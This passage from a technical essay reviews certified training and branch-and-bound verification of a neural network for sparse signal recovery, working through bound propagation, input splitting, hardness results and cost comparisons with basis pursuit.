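| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |

The first certified figure covers only 500 images, and the 2022 attack was not AutoAttack. The networks and verifiers also differ, so gaps of a point or less don't mean much. IBP-R reached 79.55% accuracy on unchanged images and 60.84% certified accuracy when De Palma reran it for the 2026 paper.

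The best certified accuracy in the table is about three points above the 2022 result. On unchanged images, every certified network is still more than six points less accurate than the adversarially trained one. There has been even less progress at radius 8/255, where Kaulen and colleagues got 35.35% certified accuracy from plain IBP and AD-CERT reached 35.84%.

Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-Dist, using the same teacher, software and settings for both. AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-Dist reached 59.80%. Most of this gap may come from tuning, because the settings were those used for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist does much better in De Palma's own experiments.

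All the certified figures may also be somewhat too high. In their main experiments, Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by looking at test results, as is common in the field, to keep their results comparable. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the results at this radius were worse for every method they tested. A completed proof for sparse recovery avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on test data.

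### Penalising large output sets

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) penalises the size of the output set instead of the triangles inside the network. The method encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope, a set whose points are each a fixed centre plus some multiple, between −1 and 1, of each direction in a list. Units can share directions, so a zonotope keeps some information about how they vary together, which IBP loses.

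For an input set of radius r, their loss is

(1 − τ)·loss(centre) + (τ/r)·size

The size is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in the directions, divided by the number of outputs. The setting τ balances accuracy at the centre against a small output set.

Koller and colleagues aimed to verify each image with a single pass and no splitting. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, set-based training reached 63.87% accuracy on unchanged images and 55.17% under attack, with proofs for 37.79% of images. The adversarially trained network reached 82.96% on unchanged images and 67.35% under attack, but the fast verifier produced no proofs for its images. SABR had proofs for slightly more images, 39.96%, but only 54.20% accuracy on unchanged images. These figures aren't comparable with the table above because they come from a different network and a much weaker verifier.

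The method shrank the output sets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their average size was 1.85, compared with 276.36 after adversarial training and 4.77 after IBP training. But the size penalty explains only part of the success. In a separate MNIST experiment, Koller and colleagues verified 89.40% of images without the penalty (τ = 0) and 94.03% with τ = 0.1. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of images, set-based training produced proofs for only 0.02% of images, compared with 3.68% for SABR.

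A proof needs to establish the sign of each logit, and a small output set doesn't guarantee that. A logit that ranges from 5 to 50 is certainly positive, but its size penalty is much larger than that of a logit that ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, whose sign is unknown. The IBP-R penalty is zero for the first and positive for the second. For sparse recovery, a size penalty over all allowed signals would also work against correctness, since every logit has to change sign somewhere in that set. Training would have to apply the penalty to one support at a time, where each logit has a single correct sign.

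## Step two: proving the network correct

The verifier now has to prove that each logit zᵢ of the trained network is positive when position i is non-zero and negative when position i is zero. It proves that zᵢ is positive by finding a lower bound on zᵢ that is above zero, and that zᵢ is negative by doing the same calculation for −zᵢ.

Bunel and colleagues compute these bounds by backward linear bound propagation and split the set of signals when a bound is too loose. This combination of bounding and splitting, known as branch and bound, is the basis of most modern verifiers, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026). Most work on these verifiers concerns images, so Bunel and colleagues had to adapt both techniques to sparse signals.

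### Backward linear bound propagation

Interval bound propagation works forwards from the inputs and keeps only a range for each unit. Backward propagation starts at the output and rewrites it, layer by layer, as a linear function of the input. The only obstacle is the ReLU, which isn't linear. If a unit's pre-activation p lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

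s·p ≤ max(0, p) ≤ U·(p − L)/(U − L)

The upper line is the top side of the triangle from the previous section. The lower line may have any slope s between 0 and 1. Stable units do not need these lines.

Take the two-unit network from the previous section, z = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25, with h₁ = max(0, 4x − 1), h₂ = max(0, 4x − 2) and x between 0 and 1. We want a lower bound on z. Since h₂ enters with a minus sign, we replace it with its upper line. Its pre-activation runs from −2 to 2, so that line is 0.5·(4x − 2) + 1, or 2x. We replace h₁, which enters with a plus sign, with its lower line. This gives

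z ≥ s·(4x − 1) − 2x + 0.25

With s = 0, the right-hand side falls to −1.75 at x = 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With s = 1, its lowest value is −0.75. With s = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the right-hand side is −0.25 for every x. This is the best bound any slope gives here, and it equals the bound from the full triangles. Every slope gives a valid bound, so software can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any point.

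The terms in x can cancel because, unlike in interval propagation, both units remain functions of the same x until the minimisation starts.

A deeper network needs the same replacement at each layer. For the network with two hidden layers from the section on training, where v holds the scaled measurements, the steps are:

1. Write zᵢ as a weighted sum of the units in the second hidden layer.
2. Replace each of those units with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight.
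3. Write their pre-activations in terms of the first hidden layer and v.
4. Replace the units of the first hidden layer in the same way, which leaves only v.
5. Substitute the measurements for v and Ax for the measurements.

The result is a linear function c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ + d that never exceeds zᵢ on the signals considered. Because of the skip connection, v affects the output by two routes, and their coefficients have to be added. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated this calculation for networks of any shape, so nobody has to derive the bounds by hand for each design. They also proved that the final linear function is always a valid bound, since every replacement can only lower it.

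The lines depend on L and U, so the verifier first needs a range for every hidden unit. It gets the tightest ranges by treating each hidden unit as the output and running the backward method on it, starting with the first layer. Using interval propagation for the hidden units and the backward method only for the output takes less compute. Bunel and colleagues use the backward method throughout. Each pre-activation in the first hidden layer is exactly linear in the signal, so its range is exact if the verifier can exactly minimise a linear function over sparse signals.

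### Minimising over sparse signals

The last step, which Xu and colleagues call concretization, turns the linear function into a number by finding its minimum over the allowed inputs. This is easy when the inputs form a single box, because each entry can take whichever end of its range gives the lower value. But the allowed sparse signals form one box for each support, and there may be millions of supports.

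Xu and colleagues had already handled input sets that aren't boxes. They verified text classifiers against an attacker who may replace up to a fixed number of words with synonyms. They found the minimum by dynamic programming, working through the sentence and keeping the lowest total for each number of replacements so far.

For sparse signals, Bunel and colleagues found a simpler method, which their paper calls Algorithm 2:

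1. For each position, calculate what it would contribute if it were non-zero. A positive coefficient contributes least when the entry is ε, so its contribution is cᵢ·ε. A negative coefficient contributes least when the entry is 1, so its contribution is cᵢ.
2. Add up the l smallest contributions.

Suppose l = 2, ε = 0.5 and c = (2, −1, −0.8, −0.3). The contributions are (1, −1, −0.8, −0.3). The two smallest are −1 and −0.8, so the minimum is −1.8, which the signal (0, 1, 1, 0) attains. The minimum would be −2.1 over the box in which every entry ranges from 0 to 1, because all three negative coefficients could count.

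This is exact because the positions don't interact. The best value at each position in the support doesn't depend on the other positions, so the best support is the l positions with the smallest contributions. The work grows in proportion to n, with no need to list supports.

Each of the two statements for a position restricts the signals further, which changes the calculation slightly. If position 1 must be non-zero, the method includes its contribution of 1 and picks only one other position, so the minimum is 1 − 1 = 0. If position 1 must be zero, the method leaves it out and picks two positions from the remaining three. To find a maximum, it minimises the function with all signs reversed.

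### Why one bound is rarely enough

Algorithm 2 finds the exact minimum of a linear function, but that function may lie far below the logit. The same function has to bound the logit for every support, so it poorly approximates a ReLU that is always on for some supports and always off for others.

The first three-number example shows this. One of three entries is non-zero and lies between 0.5 and 1, the measurements are y₁ = x₁ + x₃ and y₂ = x₂ + x₃, and the third logit is

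z₃ = y₁ − max(0, y₁ − y₂) − 0.25

Suppose the verifier wants to prove that z₃ is negative whenever position 3 is zero. The ReLU's pre-activation is then x₁ − x₂, which ranges from −1 to 1, so the unit is unstable. An upper bound on z₃ needs the lower line, which gives

z₃ ≤ (1 − s)·x₁ + s·x₂ − 0.25

The best slope, 0.5, gives a bound of 0.25. The true value is −0.25 for all these signals, so the statement holds but the bound doesn't prove it.

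Computing a separate bound for each of the two supports completes the proof, whereas a single bound covering both does not. When position 1 is non-zero, the pre-activation is at least 0.5, so the unit is always on and z₃ is exactly −0.25. When position 2 is non-zero, the unit is always off, and z₃ is again −0.25.

Bunel and colleagues measured the same effect on a network for signals of length 50 with 30 measurements. For a given position, they sampled 5,000 parts of the allowed set by forcing randomly chosen other positions to be zero or non-zero. For each part, they counted the remaining supports and computed the lower bound on the logit. The bound tended to be looser for parts that covered more supports. They plot this only for position 49, but it agrees with the example above.

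Because of this result, they chose to split the set of inputs, whereas most verifiers for image classifiers split on the states of ReLU units. Input splitting is also fast, because each bound takes one backward pass and no inner optimisation.

### Choosing the next non-zero position

The obvious way to split is to pick a position and separate the signals that are non-zero there from those that are zero. Bunel and colleagues reject this because the two parts are very unequal, but the counts they print are wrong. For n = 50 and l = 5, the paper gives the number of supports as about 2.1 billion in total, with 2.1 million in the non-zero part and 1.9 billion in the zero part. The correct numbers are:

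| Part | Formula | Supports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All allowed signals | C(50, 5) | 2,118,760 | 100% |
| Chosen position non-zero | C(49, 4) | 211,876 | 10% |
| Chosen position zero | C(49, 5) | 1,906,884 | 90% |

So the smaller part holds a tenth of the supports, not a thousandth, and the split is still lopsided but much less so than the paper suggests. Even after the verifier sets ten positions to zero, 658,008 supports remain, 31% of the original number. If looseness depends mainly on the number of supports, the bounds on these leftover parts will improve slowly.

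Their own rule goes through the positions in order and asks which one is the next to be non-zero. Each possible answer becomes a part. With five positions and two non-zero entries, the first split gives:

| First non-zero position | Possible supports | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5} | 4 |
| 2 | {2, 3}, {2, 4}, {2, 5} | 3 |
| 3 | {3, 4}, {3, 5} | 2 |
| 4 | {4, 5} | 1 |

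These are all ten supports, each appearing once. Position 5 can't hold the first non-zero entry, because no position would be left for the second. If the verifier can't prove the network correct on one of these parts, it splits that part again by the position of the second non-zero entry, which fixes the support completely.

For n = 50 and l = 5, the first split produces 46 non-empty parts. The largest has 211,876 supports and the smallest has one, so the parts are still unequal, but all are much smaller than the original set. At most five such splits are needed to fix the support. The obvious rule could need 45 if the non-zero entries are all at the end.

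A series of zero/non-zero splits in the same order would produce the same parts. The new rule saves time by not computing bounds for the intermediate sets, such as all signals that are zero in the first seven positions. It loses time when one of those sets would have been easy to prove without splitting it further.

The rule also ignores information from the bounds. Li and colleagues describe a rule for boxes that uses it. Their rule multiplies each input's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of that input's range, then splits the input with the largest absolute result, since this input contributes most to the variation in the bound. A sparse version could start with the positions whose contributions differ most from the rest, but Bunel and colleagues don't report trying this.

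### The complete procedure

Algorithm 3 in the paper puts these pieces together. To prove that zᵢ is positive whenever position i is non-zero, it works as follows:

1. Start a list with one part, containing all allowed signals that are non-zero at position i.
2. Take a part off the list and compute a lower bound on zᵢ over it.
3. Draw a signal from the part and run the network on it. If zᵢ is negative, stop and return the signal as a counterexample.
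4. If the lower bound is negative, split the part and put the new parts on the list. Otherwise the part needs no more work.
5. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty, then report that the statement is true.

The paper presents this only for the positive statement. The proof of the negative statement starts from the signals that are zero at position i and uses upper bounds. For n = 50 and l = 5, it covers nine times as many supports as the proof of the positive statement.

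If the support of a part is already fixed and the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits on values by halving the widest range among the non-zero entries. For example, a part with five entries between 0.5 and 1 becomes two parts, with one of those entries between 0.5 and 0.75 in the first part and between 0.75 and 1 in the second.

Splitting makes counterexamples easier to find in the faulty version of the three-number network. Its third logit is a − 0.55 when position 3 holds the value a, so it fails for a between 0.5 and 0.55. The lower bound over the whole range is −0.05, which proves neither correctness nor failure. A signal drawn uniformly from this range has a 10% chance of being a counterexample. After one halving, the upper half has a lower bound of 0.2 and is proved correct, while a sample from the lower half has a 20% chance of failing. Three more halvings of the lower part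 raise that chance to 40%, 80% and then 100%.

An empty list proves that the logit has the right sign for every allowed signal. When the verifier splits a part, the new parts together contain every signal in the old one. It removes a part for good only if a valid bound shows that the logit has the right sign throughout that part. So once the list is empty, every allowed signal was in a part with such a bound. The proof doesn't depend on the random samples, which only help the verifier end a hopeless attempt early.

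The procedure as printed accepts a lower bound of exactly zero, which would allow a logit of zero, but the specification requires a positive logit. Requiring a bound above zero closes this small gap. The argument also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results.

Given enough time, the procedure should reach an answer in nearly every case. As the ranges shrink, L and U move closer together. The ReLU is at most (U − L)/4 below its upper line and at most U − L above its lower line, so both errors shrink towards zero. If the logit stays above some positive margin, the bounds eventually become tight enough to prove it. If the logit is negative somewhere, it is also negative at nearby signals, so sampling from smaller and smaller parts will find a signal where it is negative. The exception is when the logit touches zero without becoming negative, because the halving could then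 go on forever.

The verification time depends on how many supports each bound can settle at once. In the worst case, the verifier has to reach every support individually and then halve ranges within each, which is no faster than listing all the supports.

### Splitting on activations

Verifiers for image classifiers usually split the inputs into those that turn an unstable ReLU on and those that leave it off. Once the verifier has split on every unstable unit, it can compute an exact bound, so the search is finite, but N unstable units can require up to 2ᴺ parts.

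In the two-unit network, splitting on the second unit gives the same parts as cutting the input range at x = 0.5. With many inputs, the border between on and off usually cuts diagonally through the input set, so the parts are no longer boxes. This makes the final minimisation harder, because the linear function's minimum over the whole box may be at a point the split excluded.

Suppose two inputs a and b each lie between −1 and 1, and the verifier must find the minimum of 2a − b in the part where a − b ≥ 0. Over the whole box the minimum is −3, at a = −1 and b = 1, but this point violates a − b ≥ 0. The minimum within the part is −1. An ordinary linear programming solver would find it, but calling one for every part is slow.

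*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this with a multiplier β for each split. In the example, we subtract β·(a − b) from the function, with β at least zero. Since a − b is never negative in this part, the subtraction never raises the function there, so the minimum of the new function over the whole box is still a valid lower bound for this part. With β = 1, the new function is a, and its minimum over the box is −1, which is the right answer.

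Any non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the software can improve the multipliers with a few steps of gradient ascent and doesn't need to find the best ones. With the best multipliers and slopes, and fixed ranges for the hidden units, the bound equals the one from linear programming. When a combination of splits is impossible, adjusting the multipliers can increase the bound without limit, so the verifier can discard that part. Plain backward propagation lacks this check, so it could keep working on parts that contain no inputs and would not always reach an answer. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete.

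The Beta-CROWN tests covered 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. On the first network, an older verifier that solves linear programs averaged 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36% of properties. Beta-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%. It examined an average of 208,018 parts, compared with 1,021 for the older verifier, but took far less time on each, partly because it could process many together on a graphics processor.

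The choice of which unit to split on also affects how long verification takes. With a simpler selection rule, Beta-CROWN examined 509,609 parts on the same network and took almost twice as long. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the unit.

The usual advice is to split inputs when a network has few of them and to split activations when it has many inputs. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls input splitting inefficient for high-dimensional inputs and cites earlier evidence that splitting on ReLUs is far more efficient. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so halving the range of each value once would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts.

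Input splitting is feasible for a signal of length 50 because five choices fix its support, and then only five numbers can vary. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that a smaller input set also makes it easy to tighten the ranges at every layer, whereas splitting on a ReLU may not help the layers before it. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) adds that input splitting works with any activation function, including smooth ones such as tanh, for which activation splitting can't give a complete verifier.

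Bunel and colleagues use activation splitting in one experiment, where some measurements record only whether a value is above or below a threshold. Such a measurement jumps from −1 to +1 when the value crosses the threshold. If a part contains signals on both sides, the measurement can take both values however small the part is, so halving ranges doesn't remove the uncertainty near the threshold. The verifier instead splits on the measurement's outcome. The experiment has four of these measurements, which gives at most 16 combinations, though there may be ReLUs to split as well. Each bound takes much longer to compute, because the verifier has to optimise the multipliers.

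### Why verification is hard in general

No known method avoids the risk of a huge number of parts, and probably no method can, because verification is NP-hard. A verifier that was fast on every network could also be used to solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

A construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows the connection using just four ReLUs per clause. It turns a logical formula with three literals in each clause into a network with one input per variable, each between 0 and 1. A literal's value v is the input itself, or one minus the input if the literal is negated. Each clause adds the following amount to the output:

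(2/3)·[max(0, v₁ − 1/2) + max(0, v₂ − 1/2) + max(0, v₃ − 1/2)] − max(0, (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)/3 − 1/3)

Suppose every input is 0 or 1, and t of a clause's three literals are true. The first term is t/3, and the second subtracts (t − 1)/3 if t is at least 1 and nothing if t is 0. So a true clause adds 1/3 to the output and a false one adds nothing. Soltanalian proves that inputs between 0 and 1 can't produce a higher output than the best choice of zeros and ones. With k clauses, the output can therefore reach k/3 if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise it never exceeds (k − 1)/3. Proving that the output always stays below k/3 is the same as proving that the formula has no solution.

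This network has a single hidden layer and one output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) had already proved that verification is hard for networks with just one layer and simple specifications, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extended the result to networks of this form.

Soltanalian shows that a little random noise in the weights doesn't, in general, make hard networks easy to verify. He adds independent noise to every weight and constant, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. For the networks in his proof, the noise changes the correct answer with a probability of at most e^(−k/8), where k is the number of clauses. With 64 clauses, this is below 0.04%. A verifier that was always right, and fast on average over the noise for every starting network, would therefore give an efficient randomised method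 for solving all NP problems, which most researchers consider impossible.

In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study whether verification gets easier when the network has few inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear. With d inputs and H hidden layers of w units each, the number of regions grows at most like w to the power H·d. A verifier could check every region. Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about how hard satisfiability is, no method is essentially faster than this in the worst case.

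This helps explain why fixing the support is so useful. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the formula gives an upper limit of 10²⁰⁰ regions for 50 free inputs, but 10²⁰ for five. Listing even 10²⁰ regions is infeasible, but the actual number may be lower, and one good bound can cover many regions. The number of supports must still stay manageable, and it grows very quickly with n and l.

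These results concern the worst network an adversary could choose, so they don't show that a particular trained network is hard to verify. Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim about typical trained networks. Bunel and colleagues can choose their networks, and they train them to be easy to verify.

### What newer verifiers add

Most verifiers in recent competitions improve branch and bound rather than replace it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the tools in that year's contest. PyRAT, which came third, splits inputs for small networks and ReLUs for larger ones. CORA splits both at the same time. NeuralSAT, which came second, borrows a technique from satisfiability solvers, learning from each contradiction it reaches to avoid repeating it.

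The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on Beta-CROWN. Its main addition in 2025 was clipping, developed by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) in *Clip-and-Verify*. Ordinary branch and bound uses a linear bound only to check whether its minimum over a part is positive. But even if the minimum is negative, the bound may be positive over much of the part, which proves the property there. Clipping removes as much of that proved region as it can before the next round.

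Suppose a part has two inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, and the linear lower bound is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. The bound's minimum is −0.5, so the part isn't proved. But the bound is positive wherever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5, so neither input can be greater than 0.5 in the unproved remainder. The verifier can therefore shrink the part to a box a quarter of the size. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because the new box still includes some inputs that are already proved. Their other version, complete clipping, keeps the exact condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 and uses it to tighten the ranges of hidden units directly.

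On a benchmark of stability proofs for controllers, α,β-CROWN examined 142 million parts without clipping, 66 million with the best version of relaxed clipping, and 5.3 million with complete clipping. Complete clipping reduces the time by much less, because it does more work on each part. It took 84 seconds in total, compared with 98 for relaxed clipping. On another benchmark, it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping, even though it examined slightly fewer parts.

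Complete clipping made the biggest difference on the hardest problem, verifying one controller of a simulated quadrotor. The verifier finished in 29 hours with complete clipping, but failed to finish within three days with relaxed clipping or no clipping.

The idea should also suit sparse signals. If we add a constant of 0.5 to the earlier example with c = (2, −1, −0.8, −0.3), l = 2 and ε = 0.5, the minimum over all allowed signals is −1.3, so the bound doesn't prove the property for the whole set. But if position 1 is non-zero, the minimum is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. This proves the property for the three supports that include position 1, so only the other three need more work. Algorithm 3 doesn't use this information, so it would compute new bounds for all six.

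## What was proved for sparse recovery and what it cost

Bunel and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of signal length (30, 40 or 50) and number of measurements they tested. Every signal had exactly five non-zero entries, each between 0.5 and 1. The verifier proved every required property of every network, so none of them misidentifies the support of any allowed signal.

A network for signals of length n needs 2n proofs, two for each position. Bunel and colleagues call a property "on" if it covers the signals that are non-zero at that position, and "off" if it covers the signals that are zero there. The amount each property has to cover grows quickly with n:

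| Signal length | Properties | Supports per "on" property | Supports per "off" property | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 23,751 | 118,755 | 5 |
| 40 | 80 | 82,251 | 575,757 | 7 |
| 50 | 100 | 211,876 | 1,906,884 | 9 |

One of the networks for length 50 used 30 measurements, and one for length 30 used 15, which is fairly mild compression. The classical uniqueness theorem requires at least ten measurements for five non-zero entries, so these networks used three times and one and a half times the minimum.

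### Reading the run times

The paper shows run times as cactus plots, which are common in work on solvers and verifiers. The horizontal axis is time per property, and the height of the curve is the share of properties that the verifier proved within that time. Suppose ten properties take 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 60, 70 and 2,000 seconds. The curve reaches 70% at 3 seconds, stays flat until 60, then rises to 80% at 60, 90% at 70 and 100% at 2,000.

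The plateaus matter a lot because a solver is correct only if all its properties hold. Stopping at 90% in the example would save 93% of the total computing time but leave one property unproved, on which the network could be wrong. The right-hand end of the curve shows the time for the slowest property. Running the proofs one after another takes the sum of all the times, which the curve doesn't show directly.

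All the curves in the paper reach 100%, and many have large plateaus. Bunel and colleagues explain that the verifier can prove some properties with little or no splitting, while others need a much finer division of the signals. Their splitting rule probably makes the jumps between plateaus larger. For an "off" property at length 50, the verifier starts with a single bound over all 1.9 million supports. If that bound is too loose, it splits the set into 45 parts by the position of the first non-zero entry. If it then had to split every part at every stage, the number of parts would rise to 1,035, then 16,215, then 194,580, and finally 1,906,884, with one support in each. Bounds usually settle many parts early, so the real numbers should be lower, but a property that needs one more stage can easily take ten times as long.

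"Off" properties took longer than "on" properties in every setting. Bunel and colleagues attribute this to the number of supports, since bounds tend to be looser when they cover more of them. An "on" property also starts with one non-zero position fixed, which leaves only four to choose.

Proofs also took longer when the network had fewer measurements. The networks in each plot share an architecture, so size can't be the reason. Bunel and colleagues suggest that fewer measurements require a more complicated, less linear function. When m equals n and A is invertible, a network needs no ReLUs. It can compute x = A⁻¹y and set each logit to xᵢ − 0.25, which is always at least 0.25 from zero. Bound propagation is exact for a linear function, so one bound would prove each property.

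They did not test this explanation, for instance by counting unstable units. Another possible reason is that fewer measurements bring different supports closer together, so the logits lie closer to zero and the bounds must be tighter. Both effects may well contribute.

The blue and orange lines in the plots represent fewer measurements according to the caption, but more according to the main text. This makes it unclear which network produced the paper's speed figures, since Bunel and colleagues identify it only as the blue one for length 50.

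### Learned and fixed sensing matrices

In the experiments above, training adjusted the sensing matrix together with the network. To see how much this helped, Bunel and colleagues also trained networks for fixed matrices whose entries they drew independently from a Gaussian distribution. Training used these matrices but did not change them.

The verifier also completed the proofs for these networks, but took longer. Learning the matrix made the biggest difference in the hardest cases, which had few measurements.

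The three-number example shows how a change of matrix can simplify a proof. With the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), any correct network must have at least one unstable unit. If we change the third column to (−1, −1), the measurements become

y₁ = x₁ − x₃

y₂ = x₂ − x₃

and three linear functions are enough:

z₁ = y₁ − 0.25

z₂ = y₂ − 0.25

z₃ = −y₁ − 0.25

If position 3 holds a value a of at least 0.5, both measurements are −a, so z₃ is a − 0.25 and the other two logits are negative. The same holds for positions 1 and 2. The network has no ReLUs, and the verifier can prove all six properties without splitting. Training is unlikely to find anything this simple for signals of length 50, but it can move the matrix in the same direction.

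The results for learned matrices apply only if the user can choose how the device measures. A single-pixel camera offers some choice, but in many instruments physics determines the matrix. In those cases, the slower proofs for fixed matrices apply. A fixed matrix might also be worse than a typical random one, and the paper has no experiments on matrices from real devices.

### Measurements reduced to a sign

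Bunel and colleagues also wanted to show that the method carries over to a new kind of measurement. They trained a network for signals of length 15 with nine measurements. Five were ordinary linear measurements. Each of the other four recorded only +1 or −1, depending on whether a weighted sum of the signal's entries reached a threshold τ:

y₁ = A₁x

y₂ = sign(A₂x − τ)

Here y₁ is a list of five numbers and y₂ is a list of four signs. The network still has to return the support, but the measurements may no longer determine the values.

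Bunel and colleagues don't state the number of non-zero entries when describing this experiment, though a later remark suggests that it was again five. If so, choosing a support leaves five unknown values and five equations, which have a solution whenever the five columns are independent. Almost any wrong support therefore fits the linear measurements exactly, and only the limits of 0.5 and 1 or the four signs can rule it out. Bunel and colleagues report that they made sure the problem could not be solved without the signs, but they don't explain how.

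The paper describes the training procedure as unchanged except for how the measurements are calculated. It doesn't discuss the fact that the signs give a gradient search no guidance, because a sign is constant on either side of its threshold and so has zero slope there. AutoPGD would have to rely on the five linear measurements, although random corners would still test the signs.

The proof needed bigger changes to the verifier, which replaced input splitting with activation splitting and the slower Beta-CROWN bounds. The verifier proved all the properties, but the run times were high for such a small problem. Signals of this length have at most 6,435 possible supports for any number of non-zero entries, compared with 2.1 million in the largest linear experiment. Adapting the verifier to a new type of measurement therefore takes expert work and can make each proof much slower.

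### A signal that basis pursuit gets wrong

To compare their network with basis pursuit, a classical method, Bunel and colleagues used signals of length 30 with five non-zero entries of at least 0.5, and 15 measurements from a fixed matrix. The verifier proved the network correct in this setting. Using a mixed integer program, an exact search, they then found an allowed signal that basis pursuit fails to recover.

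They report the size of the failure as ‖Ax_b* − Ax_b‖ > 0.2, where x_b* is the true signal and x_b is the answer from basis pursuit. This can't be right as printed, because basis pursuit only considers signals that fit the measurements, so Ax_b* and Ax_b must be equal. They probably meant the distance between the two signals, ‖x_b* − x_b‖. The error doesn't cast much doubt on the failure itself, which theory leads us to expect.

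*Average Case Recovery Analysis of Tomographic Compressive Sensing*, in its summary of results by Donoho and Tanner, distinguishes two limits on the number of non-zero entries. Below the "strong" limit, basis pursuit recovers every signal, and below the higher "weak" limit it recovers a signal with overwhelming probability. As *Average Case Recovery Analysis of Tomographic Compressive Sensing* (2012) gives them, the limits for Gaussian matrices, as fractions of m, are approximately

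strong: 1 / (2e·ln(n/m))

weak: 1 / (2·ln(n/m))

With n = 30 and m = 15, these limits are about 0.27 and 0.72. The experiment's ratio was 5/15, or about 0.33, which lies between them, so basis pursuit would recover most signals but not all. This is only a rough guide, because the formulas are approximations for large problems with n much greater than m.

If basis pursuit fails on one positive signal, it fails on every positive signal with the same support. Suppose another signal that fits the measurements has a smaller sum of absolute values than the true one. Because the sum is convex, even a very short move from the true signal towards the other one lowers it. For a given move that is short enough, the change in the sum depends only on which entries of the true signal are non-zero and on their signs. A short enough move in the same direction therefore lowers the sum for every other positive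 signal with the same support.

Running basis pursuit once for each of the 142,506 supports would therefore count the failures exactly, apart from ties. Bunel and colleagues report only one signal, so we don't know whether basis pursuit fails on one support or on thousands.

They acknowledge that basis pursuit was not given the smallest allowed nonzero value, 0.5, which a linear program can't use. But the version they print also omits the requirement that every entry lie between 0 and 1, which is easy to include as linear constraints.

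Such constraints can turn a failure into a success. Consider

y₁ = x₁ + 0.4x₃

y₂ = x₂ − 0.4x₃

The signal (0, 0, 0.6) gives the measurements 0.24 and −0.24. Basis pursuit returns (0.24, −0.24, 0), whose absolute values sum to 0.48 instead of 0.6. Forbidding negative entries rules this answer out. Adding the two equations gives x₁ + x₂ = 0, so both entries must then be zero, and the true signal is the only solution. *Phase Transition of Convex Programs for Linear Inverse Problems* (2018) calculates separate success thresholds for minimisation with and without this constraint. A comparison that included both thresholds would have been fairer and might have given a different result.

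The network was not compared with basis pursuit on signals of length 50 either. With 30 measurements, basis pursuit might recover every allowed signal, and the network's advantage would then be its speed.

### Comparing the costs

Processing one signal at a time, the network took 0.27 milliseconds per signal on a GPU and 2.1 milliseconds on a CPU. Processing signals in batches would lower the average time per signal.

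The paper states that traditional solvers take seconds per signal, but it reports no experiment to support this and doesn't name the solver or the problem size. The figure seems high for basis pursuit. For a signal of length 50, the linear program has 100 variables, and modern software normally solves a program of that size in a few milliseconds. The network would still be faster, but perhaps by a factor of ten or less on an ordinary processor, rather than a thousand.

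This greatly affects how soon the network makes up the time spent on its proofs. Suppose the proofs for one network take three hours. If the network saves one second per signal, it makes up that time after 10,800 signals. If it saves two milliseconds, it needs 5.4 million signals. Training time raises both numbers. A device that takes thousands of measurements per second would process 5.4 million signals within an hour. For a laboratory that reconstructs a few hundred signals a day, basis pursuit would be the better choice unless it gave wrong answers.

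Bunel and colleagues also list the verification time of traditional solvers as zero, because these solvers are "correct by construction". That is true of a solver that tries every support, provided the measurements determine the answer. Basis pursuit is guaranteed to solve its linear program, but the solution is the sparse signal only if the matrix has the right properties. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) proved that computing the best constants for two well-known conditions, the restricted isometry property and the nullspace property, is NP-hard in general. A third condition, based on mutual coherence, is easy to check, but a user whose matrix doesn't meet it can still face a hard verification problem with basis pursuit.

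At these sizes, it is still feasible to run basis pursuit once per support. For positive signals of length 50, this would take 2.1 million linear programs, or a little over half an hour at one millisecond each, which is no slower than many of the network proofs. The number of supports rises steeply with the number of non-zero entries, so this approach soon becomes impractical.

Another question about iterative solvers is how close they get to the answer in a fixed number of steps. *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2024) studies this for ISTA, a classical method for recovering sparse signals from noisy measurements. In an experiment with signals of length 20 and 15 measurements, an exact search computed the most the solver could still be moving after a given number of steps. This was almost a hundred times smaller than the limit from an established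 general analysis. Even a classical solver can therefore need a separate exact search to prove how it behaves on a specific small problem.

The learned solver's clearest disadvantage is still that it must be retrained and proved correct again whenever the problem changes, which would be every day for an instrument that is recalibrated daily.

### What the paper leaves out

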